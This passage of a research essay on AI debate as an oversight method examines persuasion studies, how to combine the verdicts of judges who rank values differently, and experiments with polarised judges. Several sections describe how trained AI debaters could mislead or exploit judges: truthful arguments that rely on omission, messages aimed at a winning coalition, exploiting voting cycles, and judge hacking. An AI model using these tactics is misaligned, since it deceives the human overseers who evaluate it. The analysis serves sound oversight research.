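| Person with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the first result is statistically significant. It means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time (1.812 / 2.812).

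The original article also concluded that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with a profile than without one. That conclusion came from a calculation error, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* (2026). The correct estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, which includes zero. So the experiment shows that GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive than humans were, but not that the profile was the reason. The profile also made little difference to the measured style of GPT-4's writing, such as its tone and how analytical it was.

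A much larger set of experiments found a clear but small benefit from personalisation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, covered 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade people of a given position, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Some models received the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. Others also trained on facts such as age, ideology and party, or used them to select replies. Conversations without personalisation moved opinion by 8.5 points on average. Personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

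Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped more, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was "Be as persuasive as you can". This is encouraging for debate, because facts can be relevant to judges with any ranking. But accuracy suffered. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An opponent could expose the false claims, though perhaps not all of them, since this version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Limiting the number of claims would make the opponent's job easier.

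Moral reframing is a more specific way to fit an argument to its audience. The speaker defends a policy with a value the listener holds, instead of the value its supporters usually cite. In the best-known experiments, Americans read short articles in favour of four policies. One article defended same-sex marriage by arguing that all citizens deserve equal treatment, and another by arguing that same-sex couples are loyal and patriotic. Conservative readers' support was 0.58 points higher on a five-point scale after the loyalty article than after the equality article, and 0.52 points higher than after an unrelated article about skiing. Liberals supported military spending more when the article presented the army as a way for poor people to get ahead.

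Other work supports the general idea but suggests caution about how large the effect is and what causes it. Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that appeals to loyalty reduced anti-mask beliefs among American conservatives, compared with unrelated messages. That comparison shows that the appeals worked, but not whether they worked because they matched the readers' values. The review in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* accepts that the experiments on the four policies support moral reframing, but considers them inconclusive on whether conservatives also respond to arguments about harm and fairness. It also describes an experiment with one-sentence arguments in which liberals were open to liberal positions whichever values the arguments cited.

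These studies mostly infer people's values from their politics. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, asked whether it helps to use each person's actual top moral value instead. In three experiments with 3,455 people, messages about climate change that matched this value modestly increased concern and support for climate policies. Messages based on a wrong guess about the person's top value backfired among moderates and conservatives. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion.

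*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar penalty for wrong guesses in experiments on donation appeals. Messages personalised for the wrong reader consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalised messages beat generic ones in only one of the two experiments.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Moral reframing experiments mainly compare an argument based on a value the reader holds with one based on a value that matters less to them. Hackenburg and colleagues compare a personalised argument with the one the model would give anyone. If most people care most about compassion, a good general argument already suits most of them, so personalising it adds little. Demographic profiles are also a poor guide to a person's values, so the harm from wrong guesses may cancel some of the benefit from right ones.

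But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues also gave their models each person's own reasons, and the benefit was still small. Their models were less persuasive when told to use moral reframing than when told simply to be persuasive. Their estimate is probably the best available for an average person talking to an AI about politics. The reframing experiments are better evidence that matching arguments to people's values can help on issues where the two sides usually appeal to different values.

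Future models may gain more from a profile. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defend an earlier experiment in which demographic personalisation did not make messages more persuasive, but they say their result may be a lower bound on the effect. GPT-4 and the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested are also well behind those of late 2026. Even a small benefit could matter, because debate training reinforces anything that wins slightly more often, and a slight advantage is enough to sway a judge who is almost undecided. Debaters can also gain without knowing a judge's values, by using the kind of rhetoric that Liu and colleagues tested on detective puzzles.

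Fitting an argument to a judge can be legitimate. A judge who puts liberty first needs to hear about Transfer, because no number of lives saved will settle the vaccination question for that judge. People seem to be bad at supplying such arguments. When 93 liberals tried to write arguments that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, only 9% appealed to a value that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do, and 34% contradicted such a value. AI debaters that explained a case in terms of the judge's values would therefore be useful.

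The same argument becomes misleading if it depends on the judge not knowing something. Suppose the hospital has only two jobs away from patients, and Alice knows this. She can truthfully say that staff who refuse the vaccine can apply to move, but a judge who cares about liberty would want to know that most of those applications would fail. A rough test is whether the judge would still accept the argument after learning everything relevant that the debater knows. An honest explanation in the judge's own terms passes this test, but Alice's argument fails because it leaves out how few jobs there are.

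Bob can defend against this by mentioning the number of jobs, but he may not think to do so unless he also knows that the judge cares about liberty. So both debaters should receive the same information about the judge, or neither should receive any. Giving them none also stops a debater that can choose its own answer from siding with the judge's known views. Based on the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters would probably lose little persuasiveness on average. But without knowing which considerations matter to the judge, they would have to address several rankings or give a conditional answer.

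### Aiming one message at a winning coalition

When a panel reads a single transcript, a debater can't say different things to different judges, but it can still choose a message that a majority will like, even if the message makes most of the panel worse off. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows how this can happen even when every statement is true and every voter reasons perfectly.

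In the model, n voters choose between the status quo and a proposal. Voter i gains δᵢ(θ) from the proposal, or loses if this number is negative, where θ is the unknown state of the world. A politician wants the proposal to pass. She can't lie, but she chooses which test to run on it, and everyone sees the result. Voters use the result to update the probability q(θ) they give each state, and voter i supports the proposal if Σ q(θ)δᵢ(θ) ≥ 0. The proposal passes if at least k voters support it.

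Alonso and Câmara give an example with three voters, three equally likely states and simple majority rule, so that k = 2:

| Voter | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1.1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1.1 |

With no test, every voter expects to lose 0.3, since (1.1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −0.3, so all three vote against the proposal. If a test revealed the exact state, two of the three would know they would lose and would vote against it. But the politician can choose a test that rules out only one of the two false states, picked at random. If it rules out c, states a and b are equally likely, and A and B each expect to gain (1.1 − 1) / 2 = 0.05. They vote for the proposal, and C is outvoted. If the test rules out a or b, a different pair supports the proposal. The proposal always passes, and on average each voter loses 0.3 compared with the status quo.

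The payoffs don't have to be selfish. Suppose a plan will serve only one of life, liberty and property and damage the other two, and three judges each put a different one first. A debater who truthfully says the plan won't serve property might win over the judges who put life and liberty first, since each can hope it will serve their own value.

In Alonso and Câmara's model, nobody opposes the politician. In a debate, Bob could break up the majority by showing which value the plan serves, since two of the three judges would then vote against it. This works only if he knows which value it is and can prove it. If he can say only that the plan does more harm than good overall, the two judges in the majority may ignore him, because they still expect to gain by their own standards.

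The example is extreme, but part of the result is general. Under any rule short of unanimity, at most k − 1 voters can be strictly better off with the politician's test than with no test. If k voters were strictly better off, she could make the test a little less informative, keep their votes and get the proposal passed more often. So under simple majority rule, her test never makes a majority of voters better off, and it can make a majority worse off. Under unanimity, her test leaves nobody worse off, because anyone who expects to lose can block the proposal. In the example above, the three payoffs add up to −0.9 in every state, so at least one voter expects to lose whatever the test shows, and the proposal would never pass under unanimity.

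A stricter voting rule can also force the politician to provide better information. Suppose 30 out of 100 proposals are good and 70 are bad, and three voters will approve a proposal only if the chance that it is good is at least 50%, 60% and 90% respectively. Under majority rule, she must persuade the voter who requires 60%. She can use a test that passes all 30 good proposals and 20 bad ones, because 30 of the 50 that pass are good, which is exactly 60%. Under unanimity, she must persuade the voter who requires 90%, so the test can pass only about three bad proposals. All three voters prefer unanimity here because they get the same good proposals and far fewer bad ones.

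Alonso and Câmara prove that every voter weakly prefers unanimity to any other rule, as in this example, if the voters agree about which states make the proposal better and about whether to approve it in each state. If they agree only about which states make the proposal better, a majority still weakly prefers any supermajority rule to a simple majority, provided the number of voters is odd and the proposal would fail under a simple majority without a test.

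Judges who rank values differently may not meet even the first condition, because evidence that a plan favours liberty over life will raise some judges' opinion of it and lower others'. Alonso and Câmara's comparison between unanimity and simple majority still holds for such judges, again provided that the proposal would otherwise fail, but their results for intermediate rules may not. Stricter rules can also block good proposals, since under unanimity one voter who would lose from a proposal in every state can veto it even if it greatly benefits everyone else. In a debate between two answers, there may be no obvious status quo, so somebody would have to decide which answer needs the larger majority.

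Keeping the judges' rankings secret might not prevent this kind of persuasion. In *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, Heese and Lauermann (2019) study large majority elections in which voters have different preferences and some private information. They show that a persuader who supplies additional information can achieve any outcome in each state of the world, without knowing the voters' preferences in detail. The result holds in at least one stable pattern of voting (an equilibrium), but not necessarily in all of them, and it may not apply to a panel of a dozen judges.

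Another remedy would be to reject any proposal whose supporter has not revealed everything relevant. Alonso and Câmara point out that some voters would do better by committing to this rule but would struggle to keep to it. Once a fairly informative test has favoured the proposal, the majority would rather approve it than punish the politician for what she left out. The developer of a debate system can commit more easily, because it can fix the rules before training starts and apply them to every verdict. However, the developer would still depend on the opponent to notice what was missing.

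## Combining the verdicts of judges with different rankings

A developer who shows one debate to several judges has to turn their verdicts into a single reward. The developer could count votes, require everyone to agree, or merge the judges' rankings into one and use it to judge the debate once. If the judges disagree only because some of them make mistakes, the best method is the one that finds the right answer most often. If they rank values differently, the choice of method can determine which answer wins.

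### Treating disagreement as noise

Theories of debate often represent all human judgment as one oracle, H, which the procedure consults when a question is small enough for a person to answer. In a 2025 version from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), H gives each question a probability distribution over answers, because people may answer the same question differently. The procedure accounts for this randomness by asking H the same question many times.

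Suppose people are asked whether saving lives matters more than free access to a river. Sixty percent say yes because they put life first, and 40% say no because they put liberty first. A single answer drawn from H is yes with probability 0.6, but a procedure that draws a thousand answers and keeps the most common one will almost always return yes. That would be the right result if the 40% had misread the question. Here they disagree because they rank the values differently, so the procedure applies the majority's ranking, even though none of its steps mentions rankings.

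Rewarding each debater with its share of the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, does not give the minority proportional influence either. Suppose only two answers are possible and 60% of the judges favour one of them. A debater that can choose its answer has an expected reward of 0.6 for the majority's answer and 0.4 for the minority's, so it will give the majority's answer every time rather than 60% of the time. Picking one judge at random for each debate produces the same expected rewards and so the same behaviour.

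Weighting votes by confidence is another common suggestion. *Cognitive Science*, UK AISI's research agenda on human supervision, asks whether it would improve alignment, and assumes that a system's outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality". The idea is sensible under that assumption, because confident people may be right more often. But suppose three judges put life first with a confidence of 60 out of 100, and two put liberty first with a confidence of 95. Liberty wins the weighted vote by 190 to 180. In this case the weights measure how strongly the judges feel. Strength of feeling may deserve some influence, but judges can exaggerate it to get their way.

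*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists "plural and contested values" separately from biased judgement among the obstacles to human supervision. It seems right to separate them, since a method that fixes one can make the other worse.

### Letting a debater overwrite some answers

Repeated sampling doesn't remove a mistake that most people share. The AISI researchers therefore propose a rule for debates in which Alice defends a statement and Bob tries to show that it is false:

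1. Bob chooses a classifier R that marks the questions on which he thinks people are wrong.
2. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to H, Bob may replace the answer with any other.
3. R may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, written Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε for x drawn from μ.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds after Bob introduces errors on a fraction ε of questions. Writing out a classifier in full could be impossible, so one proposal is to use a frozen copy of Bob instead. The debaters can ask the copy whether it would overwrite a particular answer, and random questions from μ test whether it does so too often.

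μ is hard to choose. It could describe the questions people ordinarily face, but trained debaters might steer towards questions that almost never come up in ordinary life. People could then be right about 98% of ordinary questions and wrong about most of the questions that decide debates. Alternatively, μ could describe the questions that trained debaters ask. Developers can observe those, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly. Also, if μ is broad enough, the questions relevant to any one debate make up a tiny fraction of it. Bob could then overwrite all of them, and Alice could win only by proving her case without human judgment.

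This rule doesn't generally let Bob speak for a minority ranking, because ε limits the share of questions he can overwrite, not the share of people who disagree with the majority. Someone who puts liberty first disagrees with a life-first majority on nearly every question where the two values conflict. If such questions make up 10% of μ and ε is 2%, Bob can overwrite at most a fifth of them, and Alice can look for an argument that uses the rest. If they make up only 1%, Bob can overwrite them all, and Alice can't win any claim that depends on putting life first.

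So the minority's influence depends on how often the two values conflict in μ, and would be the same whether 40% of people put liberty first or nobody did. The rule suits errors that are rare and hard to locate in advance. A minority ranking produces disagreements in predictable places, and correcting only some of them would leave H with a mix of answers that no single ranking supports.

### The same arithmetic for errors and values

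Condorcet's jury theorem dates from 1785 and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, applies to choices between two options. Suppose each of five judges is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

For 25 judges it is 0.846, and for 101 it is 0.979. This is a good reason to pay for more judges.

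Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 60% of people hold ranking A and 40% hold ranking B. The probability that most of a random panel of five hold A is also 0.683, and the figures for 25 and 101 judges are the same as before. But these figures now measure how often the panel's majority holds the more common ranking. Someone who holds B gets their preferred verdict from 40% of single judges, 32% of panels of five and 2% of panels of 101. A larger panel is more likely to side with the majority, but that isn't evidence that the majority's ranking is better.

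All five judges hold A with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078, and all five hold B with probability 0.010. The other 91% of panels contain both rankings. A developer who records only the winner loses this information.

A standard warning about voting concerns judges who share mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, gives the variance of a panel's error as

(1/K) × e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ],

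where K is the number of judges, e is each judge's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. Otherwise it can't fall below ρe(1 − e), however many judges the developer adds. This check won't detect differences in values, because judges drawn at random from a large population can vote independently of one another whatever they value.

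### Asking whether an answer is acceptable

The question that judges answer matters as much as how the developer counts their votes. Suppose the town by the river can build a high wall, build a lower wall with gates, or build nothing. The 60% who put life first prefer the high wall, then the gated wall, then nothing. The 40% who put liberty first rank the options in the opposite order. Everyone could accept the gated wall, but liberty-first people could not accept the high wall, and life-first people could not accept no wall.

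If a debate is about which plan is better, the high wall beats each of the others with 60% of the votes, including the only plan that everybody would accept. Debaters who can choose their answers will therefore defend the high wall, which 40% of people find unacceptable.

The developer could instead have one debater propose a plan and the other criticise it, and ask each judge, "Is this acceptable?" Here "acceptable" has its everyday meaning, not the formal one, so a judge can find two incompatible plans acceptable. For random panels of five, the plans pass with these probabilities:

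| Plan | People who find it acceptable | Passes by majority | Passes unanimously |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | 60% | 0.683 | 0.078 |
| Gated wall | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| No wall | 40% | 0.317 | 0.010 |

Changing the question is enough to make the gated wall the most rewarding proposal, even under majority rule. Requiring unanimity also gives debaters a reason to keep looking for wider agreement. With a panel of 25 and majority rule, a plan that 70% of people accept already passes 98% of the time, so a debater gains almost nothing by raising acceptance to 95%. With a panel of five that must be unanimous, the same improvement raises the chance of passing from 17% to 77%.

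Requiring unanimity leaves many debates without a decision. A plan that 90% of people accept wins unanimous approval from a panel of five only 59% of the time, and from a panel of twelve only 28% of the time. On questions where people disagree deeply, there may be no plan that comes close to 90% acceptance.

Discarding the undecided debates and training on the rest can favour the majority even more. If judges choose between A's answer and B's answer and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, panels of five will favour A's answer in 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.010), or 88%, of the debates that remain. The 40% minority that the rule was supposed to protect is left with 12% of the training signal. Giving the proposer no reward when the panel is split avoids this, because the split then counts against the proposal.

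Unanimity also gives judges a reason to reject more plans, since a judge who calls every plan except their favourite unacceptable can block all the others. Debaters may learn to propose something vague that nobody would reject, such as "the town should balance safety and access", which doesn't specify what to build. Judges would need to reject answers that don't settle the question.

Complete agreement can also be suspicious. *When Consensus Acquits* discusses the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court in which a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal. Under standard theory, every additional vote to convict is further evidence of guilt, but this assumes that the judges' evidence is independent, which fails if someone can capture the whole court. Similarly, a debater that finds a trick that works on every judge will get a unanimous verdict. Ordinary agreement is too useful to discard for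 this reason, but a developer could send a sample of unanimous verdicts to people who have not seen the debate and ask them to check the facts.

### Every argument wins, but no ranking accepts them all

So far the panel has voted only on the final answer. A developer might want it to vote on each argument too, perhaps to train a model that predicts human verdicts. With three values, the panel's verdicts on the arguments can form a combination that no single judge could hold.

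Suppose a city is deciding whether to let a protest march use a narrow street. The debate contains three arguments:

- a (liberty): People may march there, whatever the city has allowed others to do.
- b (safety): The street is dangerous for a crowd, which is a good reason to stop the march.
- c (fairness): The city let football fans parade there, so it would be unfair to hold the danger against the marchers.

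Argument b attacks a. Argument c attacks b, because it denies that the danger should count. Argument a attacks c, because if people have a right to march anyway, the comparison with football fans is beside the point. Three judges with different rankings reach these results:

| Judge's ranking | Attack that succeeds | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty > safety > fairness | a on c | accepted | accepted | rejected |
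| Safety > fairness > liberty | c's and a's attacks fail, b on a succeeds | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| Fairness > liberty > safety | c on b | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Majority | none | accepted | accepted | accepted |

Each judge rejects one argument, but each argument wins by two votes to one. The panel therefore accepts both that the danger is a good reason to stop the march and that the city may not hold the danger against the marchers. The first judge accepts b and the third accepts c, but only the second accepts both. That judge thinks the march should not go ahead, although the panel's verdict is that it should.

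No ranking supports all three arguments. For a to survive b's attack, liberty must rank above safety. For b to survive c's, safety must rank above fairness, and for c to survive a's, fairness must rank above liberty. A majority of the panel holds each of these preferences, but together they form a cycle, so voting on pairs of values doesn't produce a consistent ranking. This problem is known as Condorcet's voting paradox.

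Because the panel's preferences form a circle, whoever controls the order of comparison can decide which value wins. If the panel first compares liberty with safety, liberty wins, and then fairness beats liberty. If it first compares safety with fairness, safety wins, and then liberty beats safety. The last value to be compared always wins, so a debater who can choose when to raise a value benefits from raising its preferred one last.

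How often a circle occurs depends on how people's rankings are distributed. If three judges picked their rankings of three values at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) would produce a circle. Real rankings are not random, and people who share a culture may produce fewer circles. But debaters who gain from a circle would have a reason to look for values that create one.

The paradox cannot arise with only two values and an odd number of judges. More than half of the judges must share one of the two rankings, so the majority accepts exactly the arguments that ranking supports. The insulin case therefore avoids the paradox as long as life and property are the only values involved.

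### Merging rankings or attacks

A more sophisticated way of merging the judges' views might avoid the paradox. In *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019) study two methods, assuming that the judges agree about the arguments, the attacks and the value each argument promotes. The first merges the judges' rankings into a collective ranking and then determines which attacks succeed under it. The second merges the judges' defeat graphs, which show the attacks that succeed for each judge.

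Their first result concerns quota rules, which keep an attack if at least a fixed share of judges think it succeeds. They prove that no quota rule always produces a defeat graph that some ranking could explain. In the proof, n arguments form a ring of attacks, each argument has its own value, and each of n judges accepts only one attack, with no two judges accepting the same one. If the quota is larger than 1/n, the rule deletes every attack, but no ranking can make all the attacks in a ring fail. The march example is the case where n is three.

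Other rules run into Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from 1951 about combining rankings of three or more options. It applies to rules that satisfy two conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- **Independence:** how the group orders two options depends only on how its members order those two.

Arrow proved that the only such rule is dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always becomes the group's. Lisowski and colleagues extend this result to defeat graphs using a framework with three values, one argument for each, and attacks between every pair of arguments. Each ranking then corresponds to exactly one defeat graph, so a good rule for merging the graphs would also be a good rule for merging rankings, and Arrow showed that none exists.

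Merging the rankings directly at least guarantees a ranking. A common method is the Borda count, which gives a value one point each time a judge ranks another value below it. Lisowski and colleagues illustrate it with three experts deciding whether to ban diesel cars. Economic viability gets 7 points, social fairness 5, environmental responsibility 4 and infrastructure efficiency 2. In this example, a majority vote on each attack gives the same defeat graph as the Borda ranking.

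In general the two methods can disagree, because the Borda count violates independence. Suppose three judges rank liberty > safety > fairness and two rank safety > fairness > liberty. If the debate involves only liberty and safety, liberty wins by 3 points to 2. If someone then makes an argument about fairness, the judges rank all three values, and safety gets 7 points, liberty 6 and fairness 2. Safety overtakes liberty although no judge has changed their mind about either. A debater relying on safety could therefore win by mentioning fairness, without attacking any argument.

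Fixing the list of values before the debate would prevent this trick, but the result would still depend on how judges rank values that may never come up. If the two safety-first judges ranked liberty above fairness instead, liberty would win by 8 points to 7, even if no argument about fairness came up. Lisowski and colleagues prove that every rule that respects unanimity has this kind of problem unless it is a dictatorship. The collective result can change with the judges' preferences even when those preferences make no difference to which attacks each judge sees succeed. The two exceptions they identify are debates with only two values and debates where at least one attack connects each pair of values, since the successful attacks then reveal each judge's whole ranking.

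Merging judges' rankings can produce a verdict that every judge rejects. In the epidemic example, people should be free to leave home under every ranking except property > life > liberty. Suppose one judge ranks property > liberty > life and another ranks life > property > liberty. Both judges conclude that people may leave home, the first because liberty outweighs the danger and the second because the government can seize the vaccine. But the Borda count gives property 3 points, life 2 and liberty 1, which produces the one ranking under which people should not be free to leave.

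This happens because the rule preserves agreement about pairs of values, and the two judges agree about only one pair, with both ranking property above liberty. They reach the same conclusion for different reasons, and merging their rankings combines the parts of each that count against that conclusion. A developer who merges rankings should therefore check whether the judges already agree on the answer before applying the merged ranking.

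Lisowski and colleagues propose a third method, in which judges report which attacks succeed for them. For each judge, the procedure picks a ranking that would explain the report. It then merges those rankings and applies the result to the original framework. Judges don't have to state their values in the abstract, and the outcome always fits some ranking. But several rankings may explain the same report, so someone has to decide in advance which one the procedure will pick, and that decision can change the outcome.

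The simplest consistent method is to adopt the view of one representative judge. This avoids circular group rankings, but on a panel of five, the other four judges' rankings may have no effect on the verdict.

### The case for diverse juries

Even if voting can't settle which ranking is right, a panel may help protect a debate against judge hacking, in which debaters learn to exploit a judge's biases. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. They argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce this risk, because a trick that works on one judge may fail on another.

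They also warn that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias. If a trick fools each judge independently with probability 0.4, it fools a majority of five with probability 0.317. If all five share the weakness it exploits, so that it fools either all of them or none, the probability stays at 0.4. They leave open how to weigh confidence, whether judges should deliberate, and whether juries should mix people with AI models. Early experiments give some support for diverse panels and for voting.

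Voudouris, Witte and Akata also consider it crucial that a jury be reliable in the worst case, over all the claims a debater could choose to make. Suppose each of three judges is wrong about 10% of claims, and their errors are independent. A majority is then wrong about only 2.8% of claims, but a dishonest debater needs to find just one of those, and training rewards it for looking. The jury makes the search harder, and how much harder probably depends on how easily debaters can discover where the judges' weaknesses overlap.

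A developer who recruits judges from different countries, professions and political parties will get people with different blind spots, but also with different rankings of values. A majority vote then filters out both the tricks that fool only a few judges and the rankings that only a few judges hold. The developer can't tell from a dissenting vote alone whether the judge was fooled or ranks values differently.

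One untested way to separate the two would be to group the judges by ranking. Given a fixed set of arguments, each ranking has one correct verdict, so the jury theorem applies within a group. The developer could take a majority vote in each group and compare the results. Suppose there are three rankings, each judge applies their own ranking correctly 80% of the time, and the judges' errors are independent. With one judge per ranking, all three verdicts are right 51% of the time. With five judges per ranking, all three majority verdicts are right 84% of the time. If the groups agree, the developer has an answer that suits all three rankings. If they disagree, the reward could go to the debater who correctly said which rankings support which answer.

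Grouping judges by ranking requires fifteen judges instead of three, and the developer has to know their rankings, which may be incomplete or misreported. Still, even a rough grouping would show whether dissenters are scattered across the panel, which suggests error, or concentrated among judges with the same ranking. Buhl and colleagues mention finding the right number and type of judges as a way to reduce systematic error. Grouping would make choosing the type more useful, because the developer could look for judges who share a ranking but have different weaknesses.

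### Competing AI providers

All these methods are designed to produce one verdict for everybody. Each person could instead consult the AI system that serves them best. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition among AI providers could then serve people with different preferences even if no provider shares anyone's goals.

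In the model, each provider first commits to a rule for how its AI system will converse. Each user then chooses a provider, talks to its system and takes an action. Users care about their own action and the state of the world, while providers care about what all the users do. For example, a drug company's system might steer patients towards the company's products. A provider can use a different rule for each user in the personalised version of the game, but must use the same rule for everyone in the anonymous version.

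The main condition, called Weak Market Alignment, has two parts. A provider's interests must approximately separate into a sum of terms, one for each user. And each user's utility uᵢ must be close to a weighted sum of the providers' interests in that user:

uᵢ ≈ Σⱼ wⱼᵢFⱼᵢ + cᵢ,

where Fⱼᵢ measures how much provider j likes user i's action, the weights wⱼᵢ are not negative, and cᵢ is a constant. Suppose a patient cares equally about being cured and saving money, one provider wants her cured, and another wants her treatment to be cheap. Neither shares her goals, but together they cover them.

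Under this condition, every user in the personalised game does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned system that knows only what the relevant providers all know. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning that no provider can gain if it alone changes its rule. Either provider could offer the patient the best advice that their shared information allows, and she would switch to it if it were better than her current advice. In an equilibrium neither provider gains from doing so, so the switch can't improve her chance of a cure or lower her costs. Those are the only things she cares about, so the new advice is no better for her than what she already gets.

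The guarantee can fail completely in the anonymous game. Collina and colleagues construct a case with two providers who know the answer to a question and two users who don't. Each user can guess or abstain. The first provider slightly wants the first user to answer correctly but cares more that the second user abstains. The second provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. Since neither can inform one user without informing the other, both say nothing useful. If a correct answer is worth 1 to a user, abstaining is worth 0.1 and there are eleven equally likely answers, both users abstain and get 0.1 instead of 1.

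Judges who read the same transcript are in a similar position to these users. But debaters have opposed interests in a single verdict, so one of them benefits from revealing any fact that would change it. This makes it harder for both to gain from silence.

Collina and colleagues recover good results for the anonymous game under a stronger condition, that each provider's utility is close to a weighted sum of the users' own utilities. If a provider can also reveal everything it knows, every user gets close to the benchmark. If it can't, it can use the first round to ask who the user is and then give the advice that suits that person. Users have no reason to lie, since no other answer would get them better advice. This resembles a debate in which a judge names a ranking and the debaters tailor their answers to it, although the judge may be less sure of their ranking than these users are of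 their preferences.

The anonymous game can stop working well when new users join. In one example, a single provider tells a single user the truth, which gives her a payoff of 1. When a second user arrives whom the provider would prefer to keep uninformed, the provider stops telling either of them anything, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. In the personalised game, the original users keep their guarantee when new users join.

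Collina and colleagues tested whether the conditions are realistic using OpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from demographic groups and language models. They treated the groups as users and the models as providers. Weighted combinations of models matched most groups' answers well, and adding models improved the match, though some groups remained harder to fit. Errors were about 40% larger under the stronger condition. These results are evidence about the range of opinions models express, but the models were not competing for users, and a company's commercial interests may have little to do with how its model answers a survey.

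The theory also assumes that users know what they want, draw the right conclusions from every conversation and choose the provider that is best for them. People often can't do this, so competition alone doesn't remove the need for something like debate. And if every provider wants something that no user wants, such as more time spent talking to its system, the providers' interests may not cover the users' interests at all.

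A more basic limit is the assumption that each user's payoff depends only on their own action. This fits a patient choosing a treatment or a traveller choosing a holiday, but not the town by the river, which has to make one decision about the wall. A resident who gets perfect personal advice still has to live with whatever the others choose.

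## Experiments with judges who start from opposed beliefs

Several experiments have shown AI-written arguments to judges who already hold a view. These experiments group or score the judges by factual belief, such as whether vaccines work, and compare every verdict with a known answer. Because the disagreements are about facts, the results are only indirect evidence about disagreements over values. They do show how well debate removes factual disagreement, which is easy to mistake for a difference in values.

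The choice of factual questions is deliberate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, point out that people hold their strongest beliefs on politically polarised topics, which often have no objective answer. If a debate changed judges' minds on such a topic, that wouldn't show that their judgment had improved.

### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

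In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed strongly. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking viral aerosols. From 650 people surveyed in the United States, the researchers selected 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

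In each debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that a claim was true or false. They had three rounds and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. The judge could question either side. In consultancy, one copy argued for a randomly assigned side, so it was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind, with these rates of correct verdicts:

| Judges' beliefs | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
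|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were right 10 percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones (not statistically significant, p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helps mainstream judges most, but both groups' accuracy rose by about seven points after debate. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate.

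When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time, and sceptics 60.9%. People who distrust official advice may also be harder for a single confident adviser to mislead, but this is only a guess, because a test of whether judges' beliefs changed the effect of the format was not significant either (p = 0.13).

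Confidence followed the same pattern. Rahman and colleagues measured how far each judge's confidence moved towards the right answer on a 100-point scale. In debate, it moved 14.6 points for sceptics and 15.3 for mainstream judges. In consultancy, it moved 6.9 points towards the right answer for sceptics, which was not statistically significant, and 12.6 points away from it for mainstream judges.

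Debate also improved calibration, the match between how confident judges are and how often they are right. The measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate lowered the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy raised it from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than always saying 50%.

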